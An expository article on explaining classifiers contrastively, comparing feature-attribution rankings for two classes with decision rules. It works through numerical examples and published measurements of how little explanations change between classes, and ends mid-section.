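# Comparing explanations for two classes: what equal feature rankings hide, and what decision rules show instead

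## Feature rankings, decision rules and the question "why this class and not that one?"

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might identify a flower's species from its measurements, or sort loan applications into "approve", "refer to an officer" and "reject". Many classifiers are too complex for anyone to follow, so researchers have built separate methods for explaining individual outputs. One of the most common kinds of explanation lists the model's features (its input variables, such as income or petal length) in order of importance.

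People often want to know why a model gave one class and not another. An obvious way to find out is to rank the features for each class and compare the rankings. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, objected that this comparison can miss the difference it is meant to find, and proposed comparing decision rules instead.

### Scores, attributions and rankings

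A classifier with several classes typically computes a numerical score for each class and returns the class with the highest one. The loan model might compute 2.1 for "approve", 1.4 for "refer" and −0.8 for "reject", and so return "approve".

An attribution is a positive or negative number that measures how much one feature contributed to one output of the model. When there are several classes, that output is the score of a single class, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Each feature therefore has a separate attribution for each class. For example, an applicant's income has one attribution for "approve" and another for "reject".

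LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with parts switched off and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most, and the weights in the formula are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME gives sneezing and headache positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one. When a model has several classes, the paper applies LIME to each class separately, so one photograph can have a different explanation for each of the model's three most likely classes.

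SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and is based on a result in game theory about dividing a payout fairly among players. The method starts from the model's expected output when no features are known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the starting point and the model's actual output.

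If the score is just a weighted sum of features, and the features are independent of one another, the SHAP calculation shrinks to one multiplication per feature:

attribution = weight × (the feature's value − its average value)

Suppose the score for "approve" rises by 0.05 for each thousand euros of income, falls by 0.10 for each thousand of debt, and rises by 0.02 for each year at the same address. An applicant earns 60 thousand (the average is 40), owes 12 thousand (the average is 5), and has lived at the same address for 11 years (the average is 6). The attributions are +1.0 for income, −0.7 for debt and +0.1 for years at the address. Their sum, +0.4, is how far this applicant's score lies above the average score.

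A feature ranking sorts the features by the size of their attributions, usually ignoring the sign. Here the order is income, debt, then years at the address. Someone who sees only the ranking cannot tell that debt counted against approval, or that income counted ten times as much as years at the address.

The order also depends on choices made before the calculation. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the choice of reference is an easy example to see. If the bank compares the same applicant with people who earn 55 thousand on average but otherwise resemble the first group, income's attribution drops to +0.25 and debt heads the list. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical orders would give 1).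 Two classes' lists are therefore worth comparing only if the same method, with the same settings, produced both. Otherwise a difference between them may come from the method rather than the classes.

### Trees, rules and surrogates

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. Each internal node holds a condition, with one branch for "true" and one for "false", and each leaf holds a class. An example in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Basic Models for Supervised Learning*, predicts whether a user will read or skip a post in an online discussion. The tree predicts "skips" if the post is long, and "reads" if it is short and starts a new thread. If the post is short and continues an old thread, the tree predicts "reads" for a known author and "skips" for an unknown one.

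Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a decision rule, which assigns a class if certain conditions on the features hold. The longest path here is the rule "if the post is short, the thread is old and the author is unknown, then the user skips the post". For a numerical feature, the condition compares the feature's value with a threshold, as in "income above 40 thousand". A tree-learning program finds thresholds by sorting the training examples by the feature and trying the possible thresholds in turn.

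In the textbook's data, the user read nine of the 18 posts. Whether the author is known doesn't help predict which ones by itself, because the user read half of the posts by known authors and half of those by unknown ones. Among short posts in old threads, though, it always determines whether the user read the post. A rule can show this dependence because it lists the conditions under which a feature matters, while an attribution must reduce it to one number.

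A tree can also serve as a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate another model. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, trained decision trees on the answers of neural networks. They measured both accuracy, the share of test cases that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity, the share on which it gives the same class as the network, correct or not. Fidelity is the relevant measure for someone who wants to understand the network. On heart-disease records, their tree had an accuracy of 81.8 percent and a fidelity of 94.1 percent. On a task of recognising stretches of DNA called promoters, accuracy was slightly higher than fidelity, at 87.6 percent against 85.7 percent.

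Craven and Shavlik's trees imitate a network across all its inputs. A local surrogate, such as LIME's linear formula, imitates a model only near one input, which is easier to do with a small tree or a short formula. Ribeiro and colleagues require the surrogate to match the model near that input, which they call local fidelity. They point out that a surrogate can meet this requirement and still describe the model poorly elsewhere.

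The measure of agreement varies. Van der Waa and colleagues use the F1 score between the surrogate's outputs and the model's, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the surrogate puts in a class most of the cases the model puts there, and few others. All such measures compare only outputs. If two features rise and fall together in the data, a tree that tests one of them may agree almost perfectly with a model that relies on the other, so high fidelity does not prove that a rule names the features the model uses.

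### Fact and foil

In the philosophy of explanation, the question "why this and not that?" contrasts a fact, which is what happened, with a foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. For a classifier, the fact is the class the model predicted, and the foil is the other class the questioner asks about. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why the fact rather than the foil?"

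In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defended the view that we explain an event by giving its causes, and understand it by knowing something of its causal history. But an event has a great many causes. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, yet normally only the spark explains it. Lipton's later essay *Making a Difference* argues that the foil, the alternative we contrast the event with, often determines which causes explain it. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. The better explanation there may be that India's government had failed to store food.

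Lipton's account borrows from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind the controlled experiment. Explaining a contrast means finding a cause in the history of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. If Smith contracted paresis (a late effect of syphilis) and Jones did not, Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast, provided that Jones did not also have syphilis.

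This is why a contrastive answer can be short. It leaves out everything the two histories share, including shared causes that neither party knows about. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hiring decision. A full account of why a firm hired a candidate would mention that the candidate applied. Nobody would mention that when explaining why the firm hired this candidate rather than that one, nor would they mention a degree that both candidates hold. Lipton adds a practical reason for asking contrastive questions. A complete causal account of why a car is belching black smoke would list many causes that the engine also needs to run. It is more useful to tell the owner why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

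Much of this carries over to classifiers. Anything that adds the same amount to the scores of two classes cannot affect which is higher, however large that amount is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore base their method on the difference between the two classes' weights in the final layer of a neural network. They illustrate the effect of changing the foil with a short biography that a model labels "dentist". The biography mentions a medical centre, which helps explain why the label is "dentist" rather than "accountant" but does little to explain why it is not "surgeon".

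Lipton's account does not fit classifiers perfectly. He conceded that it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, as with Smith and Jones. It has trouble explaining why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is no second thermometer. A classifier's output usually raises the same problem. When a model approves an application, the rejection of that application never happened, so whoever explains the output has to supply the other half of the comparison. Feature rankings do this by setting two scores for the same input side by side, while decision rules give the conditions an input would have to meet to get the other class.

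Lipton also left open what an explanation should include when there are several differences and some of them conflict, as is usual for a classifier with dozens of features.

### The objection

Van der Waa and colleagues complain that feature lists are either long or cut off at an arbitrary point, and that they do not show what role a feature plays. A contrast with a foil should help with the length. They write that the straightforward way to draw this contrast is to compare the ordered lists for the two classes and see how far each feature's rank differs. However, they object that a feature with the same rank in both lists "can be used in entirely different ways for the fact and foil classes".

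Suppose, for example, that each additional thousand euros of income in the loan model raises the score for "approve" by 0.05 and lowers the score for "reject" by the same amount. For the applicant who earns 60 thousand euros, income's attribution is +1.0 for "approve" and −1.0 for "reject", and income may well rank first for both classes. Someone who looks only for features whose rank has changed will then overlook income, even though it separates the two classes more than any other feature.

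"Entirely different ways" can cover more than a reversed sign. A feature might raise both scores but take effect at a different threshold for each, or it might matter to one class only in combination with another feature, like the author of the post in the textbook's tree. Signed attributions show the reversal in the loan example, but they don't show a threshold or a dependence on another feature, so that part of the objection still holds against them.

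In 2017, Lundberg and Lee had already used attributions to contrast two classes without ranking features by their attributions. They chose which pixels to erase from images of a handwritten 8 so that a network would classify it as a 3, and measured how much the odds shifted. The 2018 objection applies to comparing ranked lists, and it leaves open how well comparing the attribution values themselves would work.

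As a remedy, van der Waa and colleagues propose taking the rules that lead to the foil, removing whatever they share with the rules that lead to the fact, and presenting the rest. Both sets of rules come from a foil tree, a local surrogate trained to distinguish the foil from every other class. The explanation gives a direction and a threshold for each of a few features.

They argue against rankings in one sentence of their paper, without a proof, a worked example or a count of how often equal ranks conceal different uses. In experiments on three small data sets, they measured the length, accuracy, fidelity and speed of the new method but did not compare its explanations with those from ranked lists. They left tests with users for later.

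One calculated example is enough to show that the failure can happen. How much it matters in practice depends on whether trained models behave that way, which has to be measured. Even if they do, rules fix the problem only if they are faithful to the model. Researchers can test this by running rule-extracting algorithms on many models, and they can sometimes prove it for models simple enough to translate into logic. Finding out whether the rules help people understand a model better requires experiments with people.

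## What calculation shows: equal rankings, different uses

Van der Waa and colleagues describe a failure in which a feature ranks equally for two classes but the model uses it differently for each. Such cases are easy to construct, and working through a few shows how much of the missing information can be recovered from signs and attribution values, and how much requires a rule.

### Six measures of agreement

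In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) defined six measures of how alike two ranked lists are. They first asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one looked at which features ranked highest, 19 at the features' signs, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

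Four of the measures compare only the top k features of each list, where the user chooses k:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two lists have in common.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both top k lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both top k lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share that appear in both with the same position and the same sign.

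The other two apply to any set of features the user selects, including all of them:

- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, the correlation between the features' positions in the two lists. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order.

Every measure except rank correlation ranges from 0 to 1. As before, a feature's rank depends on the size of its attribution, not its sign.

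None of the six measures uses the size of an attribution except to order features. This is reasonable because Krishna and colleagues designed the measures for two methods that explain the same output, and 24 of the 25 data scientists thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. For example, LIME's values are the weights of a fitted formula, while SHAP's add up to a change in the model's output.

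That reason doesn't apply when one method explains two classes. The values then have the same units, and subtracting one from the other makes sense. Disagreement also means something different. One of the data scientists described two explanations of the same loan denial, with bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one and against it in the other. That is a problem for anyone who has to choose between them. But if a single method gives bankruptcy opposite signs for "approve" and "reject", the opposite signs help answer "why reject rather than approve?"

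### A feature that heads both lists and separates nothing

Take a model with two classes, A and B, and three features:

score for A = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

score for B = 4x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.1x₃

Suppose the features are independent, each averages zero, and the input has a value of 1 for all three. Each SHAP attribution then equals the feature's weight, which gives (4, 2, 1) for A and (4, 1.5, 0.1) for B. The features have the same order and signs in both, so all six measures equal 1 for any k. Correlating the attribution values themselves does not help either, because their Pearson correlation is 0.9996.

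The model returns A, which scores 7 to B's 5.6. To find out why it returned A rather than B, we subtract each feature's attribution for B from its attribution for A. The result is the feature's difference attribution.

| Feature | Attribution for A | Attribution for B | Difference attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 7 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

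Feature x₁, at the top of both lists, contributes nothing to A's lead of 1.4, while x₃, at the bottom, contributes almost two-thirds of it. If x₁ falls to its average of zero, A's score drops to 3 and B's to 1.6, so the lead is still 1.4. If x₃ falls to zero instead, the scores are 6 and 5.5, and the lead shrinks to 0.5.

Comparing ranks can also make a feature seem to separate the classes when it does not. Suppose the attributions were (4, 3, 1) for A and (2, 3, 1) for B. The first two features would swap ranks between the classes, but the difference attributions are (2, 0, 0), so only the first feature helps to separate them.

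For Shapley values, it makes no difference whether one subtracts the attributions or applies the method directly to the difference between the scores. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give the formula in a study of models that process financial text. If φₖ(s) is feature k's attribution for an output s, then

φₖ(s_A − s_B) = φₖ(s_A) − φₖ(s_B)

This holds because a Shapley value is an average of changes in the output, and the change in a difference is the difference between two changes. It also holds for gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with a small change in a feature. For LIME, it holds if the method uses the same altered copies of the input and keeps the same features for both classes. With SHAP, difference attributions add up to the fact's lead over the foil minus the average lead. In the example, the average lead is zero, so they add up to the whole lead.

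The model's predictions don't determine the size of the part that the two scores share, so the large weight on x₁ in both scores is less contrived than it may look. Neural networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every class's score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever that function is. For instance, adding 5x₃ to both scores changes the attributions to (4, 2, 6) for A and (4, 1.5, 5.1) for B, so x₃ now ranks first for both classes. The predictions and the difference attributions stay the same.

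Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the scores and gradients of individual classes are "meaningless on their own". Yet they note that the gradients of trained networks are far from arbitrary and often highlight sensible parts of an image. They suggest that this is because a class's score partly reflects how typical the input is of that class. If so, a feature can rank first for both classes because it makes the input look like both a typical A and a typical B. This is informative about each class but does not answer the contrastive question.

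Difference attributions also require a choice between scores and probabilities. Chen and Guo use probabilities. Suppose the model has a third class, C, whose score is always 3. When x₁ is 0 and the other two features are 1, softmax gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.11. Raising x₁ to 1 changes these to 0.79 and 0.19. The gap between them grows from 0.34 to 0.60, so a difference attribution computed from probabilities attributes part of the gap to x₁. But A is about four times as likely as B in both cases, and raising x₁ only moves probability from C to A and B. Scores are the better choice for the question "why A rather than B?" because whatever contributes equally to both classes' scores cancels out.

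Even the sign of an attribution can depend on this choice. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes a model in which two features at their average values have Shapley values of zero for the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities) but positive values for the probability itself. Near the average, the same feature's Shapley value can have opposite signs on the two scales.

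In the linear example, a rule adds little to the difference attributions. The model scores A above B whenever 0.5x₂ + 0.9x₃ is above zero, and the difference attributions are the weights 0.5 and 0.9. When x₂ is 1, the answer changes to B once x₃ falls below about −0.56. A rule could give this threshold, but the threshold changes with x₂. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time would need many small rules to approximate the sloping boundary, which the two difference attributions describe exactly.

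### With two classes, the rankings always match

Many classifiers assign probabilities to just two classes. Suppose a loan model with only "approve" and "reject" gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of approval, compared with an average of 0.5. Income contributes +0.25, years at the same address +0.10 and debt −0.05. The probability of rejection is 0.2, and the attributions for rejection are −0.25, −0.10 and +0.05.

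The numbers mirror each other because the two probabilities add up to one. If p is the probability of approval, the probability of rejection is 1 − p. The constant 1 does not depend on any feature, so it gets an attribution of zero. For any method that is linear in the output, as Shapley values and gradients are, it follows that

φₖ(1 − p) = −φₖ(p)

Each feature thus has the same absolute attribution for both classes, so the two unsigned rankings are identical. The four measures that ignore signs always equal 1. The two that use signs always equal 0, provided that no attribution in the top k is zero. Because these results are the same for every model and every input, they tell us nothing about the model. One of the three data sets on which van der Waa and colleagues tested their method, a diabetes data set, has only two classes, so comparing such rankings on it could not have revealed anything.

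In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) show how a ranking can completely hide a reversal. They compare two explanations whose attributions have identical sizes. The rank correlation is 1.00, but the ordinary correlation between the signed values is −0.83.

With two classes, however, a single list of signed attributions is already a contrastive explanation, so nobody needs to compare two lists. In the loan example, income's difference attribution is 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5, twice its attribution for "approve", and the same doubling applies to every other feature. Explaining why the model gave "approve" is therefore the same as explaining why it gave "approve" rather than "reject".

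The mirror image appears only if one explains probabilities. A two-class network may compute a separate score for each class, as in the example with A and B, and those scores need not be opposites. Their difference equals the log-odds of A against B, so explaining the log-odds gives the difference attributions (0, 0.5, 0.9) directly.

With three or more classes, a feature's attributions for the class probabilities still add up to zero, but no two of them have to be opposites. Two are nearly opposite when the other classes contribute almost nothing to that sum. For example, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, used a contrastive method on photographs of birds and obtained nearly complementary maps for the two most likely species.

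*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) objects to explaining each class separately, because doing so ignores that the probabilities form a single distribution. It proposes a version of Shapley values that treats the whole distribution as one object. A common shortcut is to add up a feature's absolute attributions over all classes. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) advises against this for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, because the sum loses the direction in which the feature pushed each class.

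### One feature, three loan tiers

Signs and subtraction recovered everything important in the examples so far, but they can fail when a class depends on a feature lying within a range.

Suppose a bank decides on income alone. It refuses applicants who earn up to 20 thousand euros, offers a small loan to those who earn more than 20 and up to 40 thousand, and offers a large loan to those who earn more. The model outputs 1 for the applicant's tier and 0 for the other two. If income is independent of the other features, SHAP gives all the others an attribution of zero, since they never change the output. Income therefore ranks first for every tier. But a refusal requires a low income, a small loan a middle one, and a large loan a high one.

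Suppose a third of applicants fall into each tier, and one applicant earns 30 thousand. The average output for each tier is 1/3, so income's attribution is +2/3 for the small loan and −1/3 for each of the other tiers. These signs give no information beyond the prediction, because the attribution is always positive for the applicant's tier and negative for the others.

Difference attributions do no better. Income gets 2/3 − (−1/3) = 1 for "why a small loan rather than a refusal?" and also 1 for "why a small loan rather than a large one?" Yet this applicant would have to earn less to be refused and more to get a large loan. The numbers would also be the same for someone who earns 21 thousand, which is close to a refusal, and someone who earns 39 thousand, which is close to a large loan.

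A positive attribution does not show that more of the feature would raise the output. Here the attribution is positive, but an extra 15 thousand euros would move the applicant out of the small-loan tier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Its theorems cover SHAP and other methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline and which treat the features of a purely additive model separately. For any attribution value and any behaviour of the model near the input, the paper shows how to construct a model that has both. Someone who knows only the attribution therefore cannot do better than guessing whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

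The theorem needs a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way far from it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. Even so, Bilodeau and colleagues found errors in a very simple family, the curves axⁿ − x with a randomly chosen a. At the point they examined, the attribution had the wrong sign with a probability between 25 and 50 percent. A difference attribution is the attribution of a single function, the fact's lead over the foil, so it can have the same problem.

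Whether it does depends on how the model arrives at its decisions. Suppose a second bank's model computes three scores from an applicant's income x, in thousands:

score for refusal = x

score for a small loan = 2x − 20

score for a large loan = 3x − 60

The small loan overtakes the refusal at 20 thousand, and the large loan overtakes the small one at 40 thousand. The two banks therefore make the same decisions, except for ties at the thresholds. If the average income is 25 thousand, the attributions for the applicant who earns 30 thousand are as follows.

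| Attribution of income | First bank (outputs of 0 or 1) | Second bank (linear scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1/3 | +5 |
| Small loan | +2/3 | +10 |
| Large loan | −1/3 | +15 |
| Small loan minus refusal | +1 | +5 |
| Small loan minus large loan | +1 | −5 |

At the second bank, the difference attributions do have the right directions. Income favours a small loan over a refusal, and a large loan over a small one. Because the scores are linear, one can also calculate the thresholds. The small loan scores 10 points higher than the large one, and this lead shrinks by one point for each additional thousand euros of income, so it disappears at 40 thousand.

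The rules are the same at both banks. An applicant gets a small loan if their income is above 20 thousand and at most 40 thousand. An applicant who asks why they didn't get a large loan can be told that it requires an income above 40 thousand. Such rules describe the decisions and do not depend on the scale of the scores behind them.

One could also find the thresholds without a rule-learning program, by running the model on many incomes and recording where its answer changes. This search in effect produces a rule. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying over attributions when the question is what would happen if a feature changed. Computing SHAP values for many applicants and plotting them against income would reveal the same jumps at 20 and 40 thousand, which a single applicant's attributions cannot show.

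Switching to another attribution method would not solve the problem. At the first bank, the gradient is zero for someone who earns 30 thousand, because a slightly higher or lower income would not change the model's output, so income would tie with every irrelevant feature. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that LIME's default version for tabular data works well on linear models, giving weights proportional to the model's own and ignoring features the model does not use. But they also show that it can give misleading explanations of models that divide the inputs into regions and give a constant output in each, as the first bank's model does.

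### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose a model has two features, each either 0 or 1. It returns A if they are equal and B if they differ. All four combinations are equally common.

The model puts the input (1, 1) in class A. If neither feature is known, the expected output for A is 0.5. Learning one feature leaves it at 0.5, since the other is equally likely to match or not. Learning both raises it to 1. Whichever feature SHAP reveals second gets the increase of 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature +0.25. For B, each gets −0.25. The two features tie for first place in both classes' rankings, and their difference attributions are both +0.5.

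The signs show that both features counted towards A. But the numbers are the same for (0, 0), so they do not show which values the features had to take. Changing either feature alone gives B, and changing both gives A again. The numbers suggest instead that each feature contributes separately, in which case changing both should move the input further from A than changing one.

Some extensions of Shapley values also assign numbers to pairs of features. In one version, each feature gets zero by itself and the pair gets 0.5, which correctly shows that only the combination matters. However, these values are the same for (1, 1) and (0, 0).

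A complete set of rules shows the difference that equal feature rankings hide. It assigns A to (1, 1) and (0, 0), and B to (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the method that van der Waa and colleagues propose would not present the complete set, because it removes the conditions that the fact and the foil share. If the tree tests the first feature and then the second, the rule for the fact is "the first is 1 and the second is 1", and the nearest rule for the foil is "the first is 1 and the second is 0". With the shared condition removed, the explanation is that the second feature would have to be 0.

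That is correct for this input as long as the first feature stays at 1. For the input (0, 0), the same procedure gives the opposite answer: the second feature would have to be 1. The answers differ because the first feature differs, and the shortened rule leaves that condition out. Shortening a rule to its contrast can therefore hide the interaction that the rule is meant to show. A tree-learning program may also fail to find the rules, because such programs usually choose one test at a time and neither feature alone helps separate the classes.

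Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, tested a similar case with trained models. They generated 1,500 data points with ten features and three classes. Class 1 consisted mostly of points whose first two features were both positive, class 2 of points where both were negative, and class 3 of points where one was positive and the other negative. They trained a decision tree, a more complex model built from many trees, and a neural network. These classified 89, 94 and 96 percent of the test points correctly, respectively.

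For all three models, the first two features had the largest average absolute SHAP values. A ranking would have identified the right features but not how their signs determined the class. Lin and Fukuyama got more information by plotting the signed SHAP values for all the classes. They found one main cluster for class 1, one for class 2 and two for class 3, and the two class 3 clusters matched the two ways the features can have opposite signs. But they had to go back to the features' original values to find out what the clusters meant, and the resulting description amounts to a rule.

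### Importance without direction

In both the loan tiers and the matching features, a feature matters a great deal, but one cannot say in general whether more of it helps or hurts. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in models that predict a number instead of a class. It ranks features by importance, meaning the average absolute SHAP value over a data set. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, using only the top features, and reports each feature's coefficient and its uncertainty next to its rank.

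They prove that the most important feature can have a coefficient of zero. In one example, the output is x₁² − 1 + x₂, where the two features are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The importance of x₁ is about 0.97 and that of x₂ about 0.80, so x₁ ranks first. But high and low values of x₁ raise the output equally, so the best straight-line fit gives x₁ a coefficient of zero. The small-loan tier has a similar shape turned upside down, because only middle incomes qualify.

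To measure how much feature importance and direction can differ, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with a function they had written themselves, so they knew the role of every feature and could calculate the SHAP values exactly. Two features had a linear effect, one had a symmetric effect, like x₁ above, and two mattered only in combination. The others were a feature correlated with one of the rest, a redundant mixture of features, and noise. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time with 2,500 observations, of which they explained 1,200.

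The rank correlation between a feature's importance and the size of its coefficient averaged only 0.46 across repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.26. On average, 56 percent of the top-ranked features had no clear direction. The linear formula still gave the correct sign for the two linear features every time, but on average it assigned a strong direction to 7 percent of the features that had none.

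The 56 percent figure depends on the mixture of features the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Correlated features may also account for some of it, because their coefficients are hard to separate even if their effects are simple. The experiment had a single numerical output, so it does not measure how often a feature has the same rank for two classes but is used differently in each.

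The same researchers also trained models on seven real data sets, where the problem was less common. The share of top-ranked features without a clear direction was zero on two data sets, between 2 and 19 percent on four, and 36 percent on the last, which concerned bicycle rentals. In one model of Californian house prices, the average number of people per household was the second most important feature, but its coefficient was −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.07, so its sign was uncertain.

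## What measurements on trained models show: explanations that barely change with the class

When researchers use one method to explain two classes of the same trained model, the two explanations are often nearly the same. One possible reason is that the method's output depends little on which class is being explained, a fault called class-insensitivity. Another is that the model relies on the same features for both classes but uses them in different ways, the situation van der Waa and colleagues had in mind. A better attribution method would fix class-insensitivity but would not answer their objection.

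DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes class discriminativeness in its catalogue of tests for explanations. Under this test, the parts of an image that support "car" should differ from those that support "dog". That is reasonable for cars and dogs, but similar explanations are correct if a model relies on the same evidence for two similar classes. The result also depends on which classes the test compares. Some studies in the catalogue compare the most likely class with the least likely one, and others with a class chosen at random.

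### Heatmaps for an image's two most likely labels

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared explanations for the two most likely labels, which tend to have the most in common. They tested five methods that produce heatmaps, which mark the image regions that count most towards a class. The best known, Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's last layers. Each of the layer's many channels records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how strongly the class's score responds to it, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. The other four methods are variations on Grad-CAM.

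For each of four image-recognition networks, the researchers drew 1,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and kept those the network classified correctly. They made one heatmap for the most likely label and one for the second most likely, selected the top 5 percent of pixels in each, and calculated the feature agreement, which is the share of pixels the two selections have in common. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50 percent. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections of 5 percent would overlap by only 5 percent on average.

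The table shows where the overlap was significantly below half. The last row is the researchers' own method, CASE.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

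The existing methods failed in 10 of 20 combinations. The p-value was 1.0 in nine of them and 0.87 in the tenth, so the overlaps tended to be above half. The study also used a second data set, CIFAR-100, but reports results on it only for DenseNet, where every method passed on all five retrained versions of the network. All the evidence of failure therefore comes from ImageNet.

An experiment with DenseNet shows that the explanation method is at least partly responsible for how little explanations change with the class. The researchers repeated the test on a normalisation layer slightly closer to the output, and four of the five existing methods now failed, while Score-CAM and CASE still passed. The network and its decisions were the same, so its use of features cannot explain the change. The researchers suggest that the number of active channels does. Fewer than 20 channels were active for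 a typical class in the original layer, compared with nearly all in the normalisation layer.

Overlap between the heatmaps for two classes does not show whether the method ignores the label or the model uses the same region differently for each class. If a region supports one label and counts against the other, it appears in only one heatmap, and the method passes the test. But if a bird's beak supports one species by its colour and another by its shape, the beak is bright in both heatmaps, just as it would be if the method ignored the label.

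### Word rankings for opposite verdicts

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, ran a similar test on text classifiers. They ranked the tokens of each text (words and parts of words) by relevance to one class and then to another, and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the range of average correlations for the BERT model on four data sets.

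| Method | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|
| Raw attention, attention rollout | 1.00 |
| Partial LRP | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Full LRP | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| TransAtt | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Six others, including Contrast-CAT | below 0.05 |

Raw attention and attention rollout give perfect correlations because they use only the attention weights, which control how the network combines information from different tokens. The network computes these weights before it scores any class, and neither method's formula includes the class. Both methods would therefore give 1.00 whatever the model had learned, so this class-insensitivity is not evidence of how a model uses words. On four other models, including Llama-2, the correlation was never below 0.999.

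Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a class's score. It divides the score among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the input. The partial version does this only for the last layers. The high correlations here are harder to interpret because they could come from the method or the model.

The low correlations are less impressive than they look, because all four data sets contain only positive and negative reviews, and the rankings are signed, with the most positive relevance first. The previous section showed that when an explanation of the probabilities for two classes is accurate, switching from one class to the other completely reverses a signed ranking and leaves an unsigned one unchanged.

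Han and colleagues report every value under 0.05 as "<0.05", so reversed rankings look the same as unrelated ones. Their formula makes the two even harder to tell apart because, as written, it correlates two lists of token positions, not the ranks of each token. If a four-token text has the order 1, 4, 3, 2 for one class and the exact reverse, 2, 3, 4, 1, for the other, the formula gives +0.33. For long texts, a complete reversal would on average give a value close to zero. The test can therefore detect a method that ignores the class, but not a model that uses the same words in opposite ways.

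For the four other models, the researchers also used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into more than two topics. The methods with correlations below 0.05 on the reviews stayed at or below 0.07 on AG News, so the low correlations do not depend on having only two classes.

Rankings that differ between the two classes are not necessarily good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. One method that passed, Att-grads, ranks tokens by how the output responds to the attention weights. On Amazon reviews, it scored only 0.06 on a measure of how far the class's probability falls as one removes the highest-ranked tokens first. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens first gave 0.64, so its ranking was closer to backwards than to correct. Partial LRP, whose rankings for the two classes were almost the same, scored 0.46 on the first measure. It may find words that affect the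 prediction without showing which class they support.

### Contrasting one class with all the others

One response to these findings is to keep attributions but make them contrastive. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang proposed a general way to do this. They had noticed that ordinary heatmaps for an image's two most likely classes look very similar, because each explains one class's score without reference to the others.

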